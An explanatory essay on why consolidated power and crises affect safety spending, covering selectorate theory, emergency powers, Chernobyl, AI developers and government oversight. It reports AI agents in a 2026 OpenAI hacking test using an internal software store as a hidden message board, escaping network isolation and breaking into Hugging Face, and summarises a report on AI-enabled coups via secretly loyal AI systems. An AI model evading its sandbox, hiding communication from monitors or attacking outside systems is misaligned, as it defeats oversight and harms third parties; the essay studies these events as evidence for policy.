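A stationary bandit who expects a coup next year has reason to take what they can now, as a roving bandit would. Suppose a vaccine programme takes ten years to produce results, and the ruler cares only about disasters during their own rule. A ruler with a 5% chance of losing power each year has a 60% chance of still being in power when the results arrive. If the yearly risk is 20%, that chance falls to 11%, so the programme is worth less than a fifth as much to them. An insecure ruler also has more urgent uses for the money, such as paying the troops who protect them.

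Elected leaders last only about half as long in office as autocrats, according to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, so on this reasoning they should be the most short-sighted. But their parties and civil services usually survive them. A policy brief from V-Dem, a research project that measures how countries are governed, finds in data from 1789 onwards that regimes with larger support coalitions last significantly longer. Narrow coalitions leave a regime more exposed to coups. A dictator may therefore outlast several American presidents and still have less reason than they do to expect today's institutions to exist in 30 years.

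If AI made revolts and coups almost impossible, a ruler could plan much further ahead. Slow projects would then be more attractive, at least those that protected the ruler. But the ruler would no longer face the threat of being overthrown, which may have persuaded Oman's sultan to pay for clinics. And even a perfectly secure ruler who is 80 has little selfish reason to fund a 30-year programme. Olson thought this was one reason subjects might prefer a monarch who cared about an heir.

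### The record of democracies and dictatorships

The most direct evidence for the coalition model comes from comparisons between countries, but critics have found serious problems with it. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues published a large set of tests in 2003. Their measure of coalition size was crude, and India and Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union in 1990 both scored 0.75 out of 1. Coalition size was also closely correlated with democracy, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

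Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the tests had counted any effect coalition size shared with democracy as an effect of coalition size alone. When they corrected this, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or changed direction. The original estimate was that people lived nearly 13.5 years longer in countries with the largest coalitions than in countries with the smallest. Clarke and Stone found that this estimate was more than four times too large, so the corrected difference is about three years at most. Their longer 2006 draft covers the results on public and private goods separately, and 22 of those 53 failed.

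A few results became stronger, including those for the number of doctors and measles immunity. These are closer to safety work than most of the other measures.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the statistical criticism and ran new tests, in which coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. In 2022 Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replaced the old measure of coalition size with one based on V-Dem's data. A laboratory experiment, *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (2015), avoided the problem of measuring real governments by assigning leaders to groups with different rules. Leaders who needed large coalitions relied heavily on public goods.

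For safety spending, it may not matter much whether rulers respond mainly to elections, a free press or the size of their coalition, because a ruler who consolidates power usually weakens all three. The distinction matters more when designing a remedy. If rulers respond mainly to the press, adding a few loyal members to a ruling council won't make anyone safer.

Other studies compare types of government without using the coalition measure. *Public Good Provision under Dictatorship and Democracy* (Deacon, 2009) found that dictatorships generally provided less schooling, safe water, sanitation and pollution control than democracies. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, Kahn (2005) examined 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many natural disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths, and democracies also had fewer deaths. Kahn estimated that a country of 100 million people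 would have about 760 fewer disaster deaths a year if income rose from $2,000 to $14,000 a person. Dictatorships tend to be poorer than democracies, so a simple comparison of death tolls would exaggerate the effect of democracy.

The economist Amartya Sen claimed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. In 1943, under British rule, India had a famine in Bengal that killed at least 2 million people. It has had no comparable famine since independence. Critics cite exceptions such as Malawi in 2002, where at least several hundred people died of hunger under an elected government, but no democracy has had a famine on the scale of China's in 1959–1961.

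Democracy did much less about ordinary hunger and disease. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India's normal death rate, which was higher than China's, caused about as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine did in total. Newspapers can photograph a famine, and the opposition can use it to demand that the government resign. Chronic malnutrition attracts less attention because it looks much the same every year. Voters may see even less before an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster, so democracies may be better than dictatorships at preventing famine but not much better at preventing catastrophes that have never happened.

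## Why consolidated power resists external checks

Newspapers and opposition parties can hold a government accountable for neglecting a famine only if the government can't close them down. An external check is a person or body outside an actor's control that can inspect, refuse, punish or remove that actor. Many checks have only one of these powers, which a determined actor can often evade.

| Power | Example | A way round it |
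|---|---|---|
| To see | An inspector reads a reactor's fault log | Keep a second, false log |
| To refuse | A parliament votes against paying for a weapon | Find money that needs no vote |
| To punish | A court fines a company for skipping tests | Get the law changed |
| To remove | Voters or directors dismiss a leader | Postpone the election or replace the directors |

When regulators lose one power, another can become useless. In the first section, a company with $50bn at stake paid for $1m of safety work only because it faced a penalty of $0.6m for refusing. That penalty could be a fine of $1.2m with a 50% chance of discovery. If the company bars inspectors from some of its sites and the chance drops to 25%, the expected penalty falls to $0.3m and the company stops paying for the safety work, even though the law and the fine haven't changed.

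### Why powerful actors ever accept checks

A check costs an actor delays, lost secrets and projects it has to drop. Call that cost C. The actor may accept it because other people would otherwise withhold something it needs, such as loans, labour, military help or votes. If their cooperation is worth D, the actor accepts the check as long as

D ≥ C

Suppose an AI developer needs to borrow $10bn. Lenders would charge 12% a year if they had to take its word about the risks, but 8% if an outside auditor could examine them. An auditor would save the developer $400m a year in interest, so the developer would accept one even if it cost $100m in fees and delays.

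The best-known historical example is England after 1688. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how the Stuart kings treated their lenders before then. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, but the Crown didn't repay the principal until 1628. Few people lent to such a borrower willingly, so the Crown obtained many of its loans by threats.

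In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and Parliament represented the kind of people who lent the money. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new long-term loans. When the government founded the Bank of England in 1694, it barred the bank from lending to the Crown without Parliament's approval. William accepted these limits because he wanted to fight France and couldn't otherwise afford to.

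Government debt rose from about £1m in 1688 to £16.7m in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731. A government that could spend £600,000 a year on interest could carry a debt of £4.3m at 14% and £20m at 3%.

Critics doubt that Parliament's new powers explain the fall in interest rates. Sussman and Yafeh show in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of lending to Britain stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. Rates also moved with wars and political instability. North and Weingast's own figures include a loan at 8% in 1698. Stasavage argues that giving several bodies a veto makes a government more trustworthy only under certain conditions, including the right balance of party interests. A parliament full of landowners who resented being taxed to pay bondholders might have been willing to default.

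The criticism weakens the claim about interest rates more than the argument about dependence. Lenders may have taken decades to trust the new system, but the king still accepted Parliament's control because he needed money it could provide.

### When the need disappears

Consolidation reduces how much money an external auditor saves the AI developer. If the developer could pay for everything from its own profits, the auditor would save it nothing and still cost $100m.

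Rulers have long tried to avoid depending on others for money. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* describes how the Stuarts repeatedly tried to become financially independent of Parliament. In the 1630s, new customs duties almost let Charles I balance his budget, and he governed without calling Parliament for 11 years. North and Weingast cite research on medieval rulers, who mostly repaid their debts but sometimes turned on their lenders after finding a more plentiful source of money. For example, Edward I of England seized the wealth of the country's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

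Other needs can disappear in similar ways. Automation and rigged elections can free a ruler from depending on workers, soldiers and voters. A country that makes its own weapons can ignore the allies who used to supply them. An actor can also escape a check without becoming self-sufficient. If five companies sell the same product, a buyer can refuse one company's conditions and buy from another.

Leaders sometimes protect checks on their power because they may need them later. A president who expects to be in opposition in five years may want independent courts, which could stop the next president from jailing opponents. Consolidated power weakens this incentive, because a leader who never expects to leave office sees no need for that protection.

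### Emergencies

A parliament may take weeks to debate a measure that is urgently needed in an epidemic. About 90% of constitutions therefore include emergency provisions, according to *State of Emergency* (2024), and these typically give the government extra powers. Leaders rarely have to break the law to use these powers. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identifies only 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful.

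Checks suspended during an emergency may not return, because the leader who gained the extra powers often helps decide when the emergency ends. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of entering an emergency in any normal year. If each emergency has a 50% chance of ending in a given year, the country spends about 17% of its time under emergency rule. If the chance of ending drops to 10%, the country spends half its time under emergency rule, even though its chance of entering an emergency hasn't changed.

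*Autocratization by Decree* examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59% and compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. A country in serious trouble is more likely to declare an emergency and more likely to lose its democracy, so neither figure shows how much damage the emergency itself did.

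Storms make a better test because no government can choose when one arrives. Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022), in *Storm Autocracies*, studied 47 island countries between 1950 and 2020, of which 35 had at least one storm and 12 had none. They chose islands because a single storm can affect most of a small island's population, whereas a hurricane in the United States leaves most of the country untouched. They left the largest and smallest countries out of the main analysis. They compared changes in democracy scores after storms with changes elsewhere, and controlled for permanent differences between countries, worldwide events and each country's long-term trend.

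A storm lowered a country's democracy score the following year by 0.69 points on a scale from −10 to 10, or 3.45% of the range. A second measure of storms, based on wind speed, air pressure and path, gave a drop of 4.25%. The paper reports this result as significant at the 1% level, but its standard error supports only the 5% level. Storms had no clear effect on democracy in coastal or landlocked countries.

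Rahman and colleagues explain the result as a bargain. After a storm, people might revolt if they get no help, so the government provides relief. In return, people tolerate it taking more power. In 1930 a hurricane killed about 2,000 people in the Dominican Republic, three and a half weeks after Rafael Trujillo became president. He organised relief quickly, and Congress suspended constitutional guarantees. By 1934 he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground.

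Foreign donors may make it easier for leaders to consolidate power after a disaster. Deakin University's *Disaster aid helps fund rise of 'storm autocrats' in island nations* reports that the loss of democracy followed disaster aid but not ordinary development aid. Donors often require democratic reforms in return for development aid but attach few conditions to disaster aid.

The effect is small. Ross's estimate for a country heavily dependent on oil is more than four times as large relative to its scale. Disasters can also weaken rulers. *The Shocking Origins of Political Transitions* (Rahman, Anbarci and colleagues, 2017) found that earthquakes had two opposing effects, one of which pushed countries towards democracy as citizens held the government responsible. And a ruler who buys support with disaster relief is still paying for one kind of safety work. The worry is that relief wins gratitude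 immediately, while stronger buildings and early warnings may go unnoticed for years.

### What happened to emergency powers after Covid-19

According to International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022), as many as 93 countries were under a state of emergency in March 2020, and the average after 1 July was 51. In *Pandemic backsliding*, Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) looked for abuses in 144 countries. They counted police brutality, official disinformation and emergency measures with no end date, but not ordinary lockdowns or postponed elections. In December 2020, 43 countries still had measures without a time limit.

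Countries that gave up checks on power and committed more of these abuses didn't report fewer Covid-19 deaths. Some governments hid deaths, but that should have made the most repressive ones look more successful than they were.

Most democracies withdrew their pandemic restrictions fairly quickly. Kneuer and Wurster (2023), in *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, conclude that the pandemic mostly worsened problems countries already had. Emergency powers are therefore most dangerous where courts and parliaments are already weak, since strong ones can usually take the powers back.

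Hungary shows how long rule by decree can last. The V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes how, on 30 March 2020, the country's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. In May 2022, when Covid-19 was no longer a convincing reason, his government declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine. Rule by decree ended on 14 May 2026, a month after Orbán lost an election, according to Erkul Dayanc's *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* (2026).

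Hungary's parliament gave up much of its power to refuse Orbán, but voters kept the power to remove him. His successor, Péter Magyar, didn't give back all the powers Orbán had gained. Kurir's *Mađar ukinuo vanredno stanje koje je uvela Orbanova vlada!* (2026) reports that the new law made some of the emergency measures permanent, including wider police powers. In September the new government also extended a separate migration emergency dating from 2016. The conditions that could justify it no longer exist, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026).

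### Why bad news doesn't reach the top

An unchecked leader may also fail to learn about a danger. An engineer who reports a fault may lose their job, while one who says nothing will probably keep it unless the fault causes an accident. Independent inspectors and journalists make silence riskier, because they might expose the fault anyway and ask who knew about it.

Suppose a reactor has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If engineers would report a flaw nine times out of ten, hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If they are so afraid that they would report it only one time in ten, hearing nothing lowers it only to about 9%. A leader who doesn't realise the engineers are afraid will still think the chance is about 1%.

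Now suppose the flaw would cause a $5bn accident and a $100m repair would prevent it. The repair is worth about $450m, but the leader thinks it is worth about $55m and refuses to pay for it. In the rule for the next dollar, B has not shrunk and the leader has plenty of money but has badly underestimated how much the repair would reduce the risk.

Something similar happened before the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. In 1975, an accident near Leningrad damaged the fuel in a reactor of the same type, and officials didn't share the lessons properly with staff at other plants. In 1983, tests in Lithuania revealed a fault in the control rods, which operators lower into the reactor to stop it. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor, and for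 a few seconds the power there could rise instead of falling.

The designers told other organisations about the fault and said they would correct it, but they left the rods as they were. The operating instructions didn't explain the danger. The Soviet nuclear regulator was new and had little independence, so it couldn't force the designers to act.

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test, seconds after operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. The plant's director then sent his superiors a report with radiation readings from instruments that couldn't measure high levels. The report omitted the much higher levels that the plant's civil defence chief had found. Soviet officials didn't evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat until about 36 hours after the explosion. They announced the accident to the world on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant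 had detected the fallout.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, later put the direct cost of the Chernobyl disaster at 18bn roubles. His government owned the reactor, the farmland and nearly every business that suffered. Like Mao's government during the Great Leap Forward, it had a strong financial reason to prevent the disaster. After the explosion, engineers modified the control rods and made other changes at the remaining reactors of this type, so the fault had not been too expensive to fix.

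Dictators know that people lie to them, and many use secret police to find out the truth. In 1979 the KGB warned the Communist Party's leaders about poor construction at Chernobyl. But operators can't learn from a secret report they aren't allowed to read, and ministers face no public pressure to act on it.

Warnings can also fail to reach the people who need them in democracies. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio and the operators mistakenly reduced the emergency cooling. Engineers at the company that built the reactor wanted to warn its other customers, but the warning didn't reach them. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor melted. External checks give people outside an organisation a chance to find bad news, though they don't guarantee that it will reach them.

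### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize a country. The report describes three ways to do this without the many soldiers and officials that coups have needed. A head of state could replace staff with personally loyal AI systems. Someone at a developer could give AI systems secret loyalties that would stay hidden after a government or army adopted them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons.

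No one has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI systems being capable enough to replace many skilled people. But secret loyalties would be a problem for any check that relied on AI. If a regulator used a developer's model to inspect the developer, a hidden instruction could make the inspection worthless.

For now, AI companies depend heavily on their staff. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he hadn't been consistently candid. The directors had the legal right to do this, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

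OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Sam Altman but not the support of the people who made the company valuable. Besides being loyal to him, many employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86bn. The directors also had limited insight into the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. A law firm's review concluded that concerns about product safety hadn't caused the dismissal. But if a board can't dismiss a chief executive over concerns about his honesty, it would probably also struggle to do so over safety.

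Workers can impose a check on a leader or protect the leader from one. If AI systems did most of the work, a chief executive wouldn't have to fear a mass resignation, but also couldn't use the threat of one against the board.

### Governments and AI developers

Under President Biden's 2023 order, developers had to tell the government when they planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and share the results of their safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that they didn't have to run any particular test. The order let officials see some of what developers were doing, but didn't let them block it. In September 2024 the government proposed a rule to make this reporting regular.

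The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions* describes what happened next. Shortly before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company led by Altman gave $5m to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. Trump then cancelled Biden's AI policies. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave money in February and March, and Elon Musk gave $5m in June. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25m in September. In December the government formally withdrew the proposed rule.

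This sequence doesn't prove that the donations caused the rule to be dropped. The Republican promise to repeal Biden's order came before the government proposed the rule, and most of these donations came after Trump had cancelled the order. The donations could still have had an influence, because a politician who hopes for more of them has a reason not to revive a rule that donors dislike.

A company can also act as a check on a government. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally used against firms with links to foreign adversaries, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, although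 it said the agreement contained similar limits.

Anthropic's refusal was a weak check because the Pentagon could buy from another company. If one company had been far ahead of all the others, its refusal would have been a much stronger check. That power might be welcome when the company refuses to help with mass surveillance, but the company could also use it to refuse a safety inspection. Most Americans had no direct say in the dispute, although the surveillance would have affected them.

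In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI developers even if they later wanted to. The plan he considers would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and let rival countries verify compliance. It depends on dangerous models requiring more chips than a developer could hide.

That may not last. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, the slower rate would reduce that to about 400 in five years, and the faster rate to fewer than 30 in two years. A model that needed a huge data centre for training may also run on a few chips, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

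Governments could also lose the will to act. As more businesses, armies and ordinary people come to rely on AI, a pause would be more disruptive. Developers will have more money for lobbying, and could use their own models to persuade the public. Barnett considers company influence reversible but the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to undo, so a government that later stopped listening to lobbyists could still be too late to prevent one.

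Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI. He admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. Someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away could accept most of his analysis and still prefer to wait, since restrictions also delay useful products and research.

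### Are fewer developers easier to inspect?

Concentration makes some checks easier. Barnett notes that a handful of factories produce almost all advanced AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Inspectors could visit all the important sites. This would be much harder if thousands of small companies owned the chips.

Suppose a government has 50 inspectors, and each has a 3% chance of spotting a given fault at the developer they inspect. If they were split evenly among five developers, they would find the fault about 26% of the time. If they all worked at one developer, they would find it about 78% of the time. But a single developer may be powerful enough to keep them out. If the five smaller developers would always admit inspectors, the inspectors are more likely to find a fault at the single large one only if it has more than about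 a one-in-three chance of letting them in.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers an extreme case, in which the US government puts all development of human-level AI into one project. She proposes seven safety features:

- reporting systems that bring dangers to leaders' attention quickly
- rules for pausing the work
- a board of technical experts with binding authority
- internal auditors and a separate team to monitor risks
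- a division to follow rival countries' progress and prepare for crises
- research on verifying international agreements
- limits on how far AI systems may take over the research

Several of these measures would help when bad news is hidden. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause without waiting for their leaders. An employee with a safety concern could have someone else argue the case, so that managers wouldn't know who raised it. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse points to a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

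Most of these safeguards would be inside the project or the executive branch that ran it. An internal auditor can find a fault, but the project's leaders may decide what happens to the auditor. The board would be stronger because Congress would give it legal authority to approve or block the training of new models. Even so, a president who controlled the country's most capable AI might ignore the board and dare Congress to respond.

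A dominant developer might not keep its monopoly. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so cheaper models will eventually come close to the best ones. That would weaken the dominant developer, but it would also give inspectors many more sites to visit.

Congress would have the most bargaining power before the project began, while the president still needed its money. It could withhold funding until the board had its own budget, access to the models and directors whom the president couldn't dismiss at will. Once the project could pay for itself, or its AI systems could do the work of the agencies that Congress funds, threatening to cut off money would achieve much less.

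## When disasters increase spending on safety

Disasters often lead people to pay for safety work they had put off, which is the main challenge to the idea that crises weaken the incentive to fund it. The designers of Chernobyl's reactor knew about the fault in its control rods for three years, but Soviet engineers corrected it only after the explosion. A disaster may make an actor take the danger more seriously and value prevention more. It may also increase the penalty for doing nothing, because voters, customers and courts are less forgiving once they have seen what can go wrong.

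### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a disaster that draws attention to a problem. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that major policy changes tend to happen when officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable solution ready and the politics are favourable. A disaster can make officials notice the problem, but little will change unless someone offers a solution before they turn to other issues.

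Thomas Birkland defined focusing events more narrowly in *After Disaster* (1997). They are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and affect a particular place or group. The public and officials also learn of them at about the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in March 1989 fits this definition well. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, but seventeen months after the spill it unanimously passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers to have double hulls. Drug-resistant infections kill far more people than oil spills do, but they spread gradually and rarely produce a focusing event.

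### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 released little radiation but was very expensive for the owners. The reactor had been in commercial service for only three months, and the clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1bn. Other nuclear companies feared that one more accident would turn the public against all of them. By the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

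INPO's inspectors grade each plant, and its leaders privately share the grades with the industry's chief executives. The industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more for insurance even if nothing goes wrong. By about 2010, INPO employed several hundred people and had a budget of roughly $100m a year. Significant safety events fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997.

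INPO was only one cause of that fall. The federal regulator also tightened its rules, and plants earned more when they ran without interruption. INPO also didn't catch every serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977 found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Still, the companies have paid for INPO for more than four decades, even though the United States has not had another meltdown in that time.

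### Do voters reward preparation?

Politicians have less reason than nuclear companies to keep paying for safety. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared presidential election results in about 3,100 American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending there in the three years before each election. They controlled for permanent differences between counties and for national changes between elections.

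When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. On average, about $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, for example as compensation for lost crops, and not when it paid for work that helps a whole town, such as clearing debris.

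The federal government spent an average of $3.05bn a year on relief and $195m on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 once later years are included. The first estimate has a wide margin of error, from about $1.60 to $13, but preparedness probably paid for itself. Healy and Malhotra also warn that the next project may achieve less than the average past one.

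When a county suffered more damage, it received more relief but no detectable increase in preparedness spending. That comparison would miss the effect of a disaster that led Congress to spend more everywhere, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. Between the 2000 and 2004 election cycles, preparedness spending doubled from $1.75 to $3.55 a person. But the whole increase came from grants to fire departments, mostly related to terrorism. Other preparedness spending, for dangers such as floods, hurricanes and earthquakes, fell by two-thirds, from $1.59 to $0.53 a person.

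Voters may want prevention more than these results suggest. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) found that most Americans they surveyed favoured spending more on prevention, even if that meant higher taxes or less relief. In real referendums, measures to prevent disasters passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters hear less about prevention than about relief because relief follows an event already in the news. They also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

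Both findings can be right, because election results depend on what voters notice as well as what they want. A politician gains no votes for building a flood barrier that nobody hears about, even if almost everyone would have approved of it.

### Panic and neglect in pandemic funding

Pandemic funding often rises after an outbreak and falls as people forget it. Between 2014 and 2016, Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. In December 2014 Congress approved about $5.4bn in emergency money, including roughly $1bn to help other countries detect and contain outbreaks. When the Zika virus spread in 2016, Congress took almost eight months to approve new money, so the government moved more than $500m from its Ebola funds in the meantime.

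By early 2018 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was running out of money for its work abroad and planned to scale back in 39 of 49 countries. Congress later replaced part of the money. In September 2019, about three months before Covid-19 appeared, an international monitoring board warned that governments had allowed a "cycle of panic and neglect".

Governments spent enormous sums responding to the Covid-19 pandemic but much less on preparing for the next outbreak. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a preparedness plan costing about $65bn over seven to ten years, or 0.4% of the estimated $16tn that Covid-19 cost the United States. Congress never funded most of the plan. The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5bn a year from abroad to prepare. A new Pandemic Fund had raised about $2bn in total by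 the end of 2023.

By 2026 the decline was severe. The United States left the WHO in January, and the WHO had cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%. These changes came on top of the cancelled vaccine projects and British aid cuts described earlier. Fading memory can't explain all of the decline, because politics and the demand for defence money also played a part. Some improvements survived, including the American network that looks for Covid-19 in wastewater, which began in September 2020 and was still running five years later.

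Extra spending prompted by a disaster may mostly disappear before the next one, so a smaller increase that lasts can be worth more than a larger one that fades. Suppose an outbreak adds $1bn a year to preparedness spending, and the next outbreak comes 20 years later. If the extra money halves every three years, only about $10m a year will be left by then, compared with $500m a year if it halves every 20 years.

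### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff found that agents were using an internal software store as a message board and as a route to other machines, but decided the test could continue.

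On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store. Staff shut it down, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an investigation of more than 17,000 recorded events. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

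The June and early July breaches caused no known damage outside OpenAI, and the company responded with a few days of repairs. It did far more after the attack on Hugging Face, which it called a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). OpenAI expanded its monitoring, and the most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. It expects them to pause the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had existed in July.

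### From a resignation to a White House deadline

The wider political response came in September. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He left two months before his shares were due to vest, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. The data analyst David Shor found that voters' concern about AI then rose as much in a week as it had in the previous year, though AI still ranked 22nd of 39 issues.

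On 12 September Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to improve itself. He promised outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman quickly made the same promise, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help control the pace of automated AI development. The following week OpenAI disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

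Anthropic had partly kept its promise by 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They couldn't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for example, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

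OpenAI was still finalising contracts with evaluators in October. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed their account.

Political funding also shifted towards AI safety. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100m. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the fund received no new donations between July and September 2026. Greg Brockman withdrew a $25m donation after OpenAI employees objected. In October, one group favouring AI safety reported $1.65m in new donations, another announced $4m in spending, and a third gave $3m to support a candidate. These figures cover only recent activity, and Leading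 the Future had already spent $28.4m, so they don't show that the safety groups had spent more overall.

The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its main commitments as internal controls, a team to check that they work, an external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

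### Promises and money

Many of these responses were promises that had cost little so far:

| Response | Already provided | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal safety work | Wider monitoring, and 77% more working weeks on safety in September than in January | Monitoring of all work in which a model can use tools |
| Outside evaluation | Access for six METR employees at Anthropic | Similar access at OpenAI |
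| British testing | The AI Security Institute's existing budget | An extra £120m, announced in October |
| White House Accord | Signatures from six companies | Auditors by 31 December and minimum standards by 31 January |

Campaign donations fund safety work only indirectly, by changing what politicians expect to gain or lose. It is also hard to know how much of the new spending would have happened without the attack, since Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety had already doubled between 2024 and 2025. The best evidence of an effect comes from OpenAI, where the time researchers spent on safety grew faster after July.

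### Could preventing small accidents reduce later effort?

If accidents persuade people to pay for safety, preventing small ones could have a hidden cost. One writer on AI safety made this argument in September 2026. It has four premises:

1. Visible accidents worry companies and governments, which then do more safety work.
2. Safety work makes visible accidents rarer.
3. Companies and governments do less when accidents become rarer.
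4. Donors don't have enough money to make up the difference.

Safety effort and accidents would then balance each other, rather like a thermostat and the temperature of a room. If a donor paid for extra safety work, accidents would become rarer and others would cut back. Suppose one more accident a year leads others to spend another g on safety, and each extra dollar of safety work prevents m accidents a year. If donors add x, total spending rises by only

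x/(1 + g·m)

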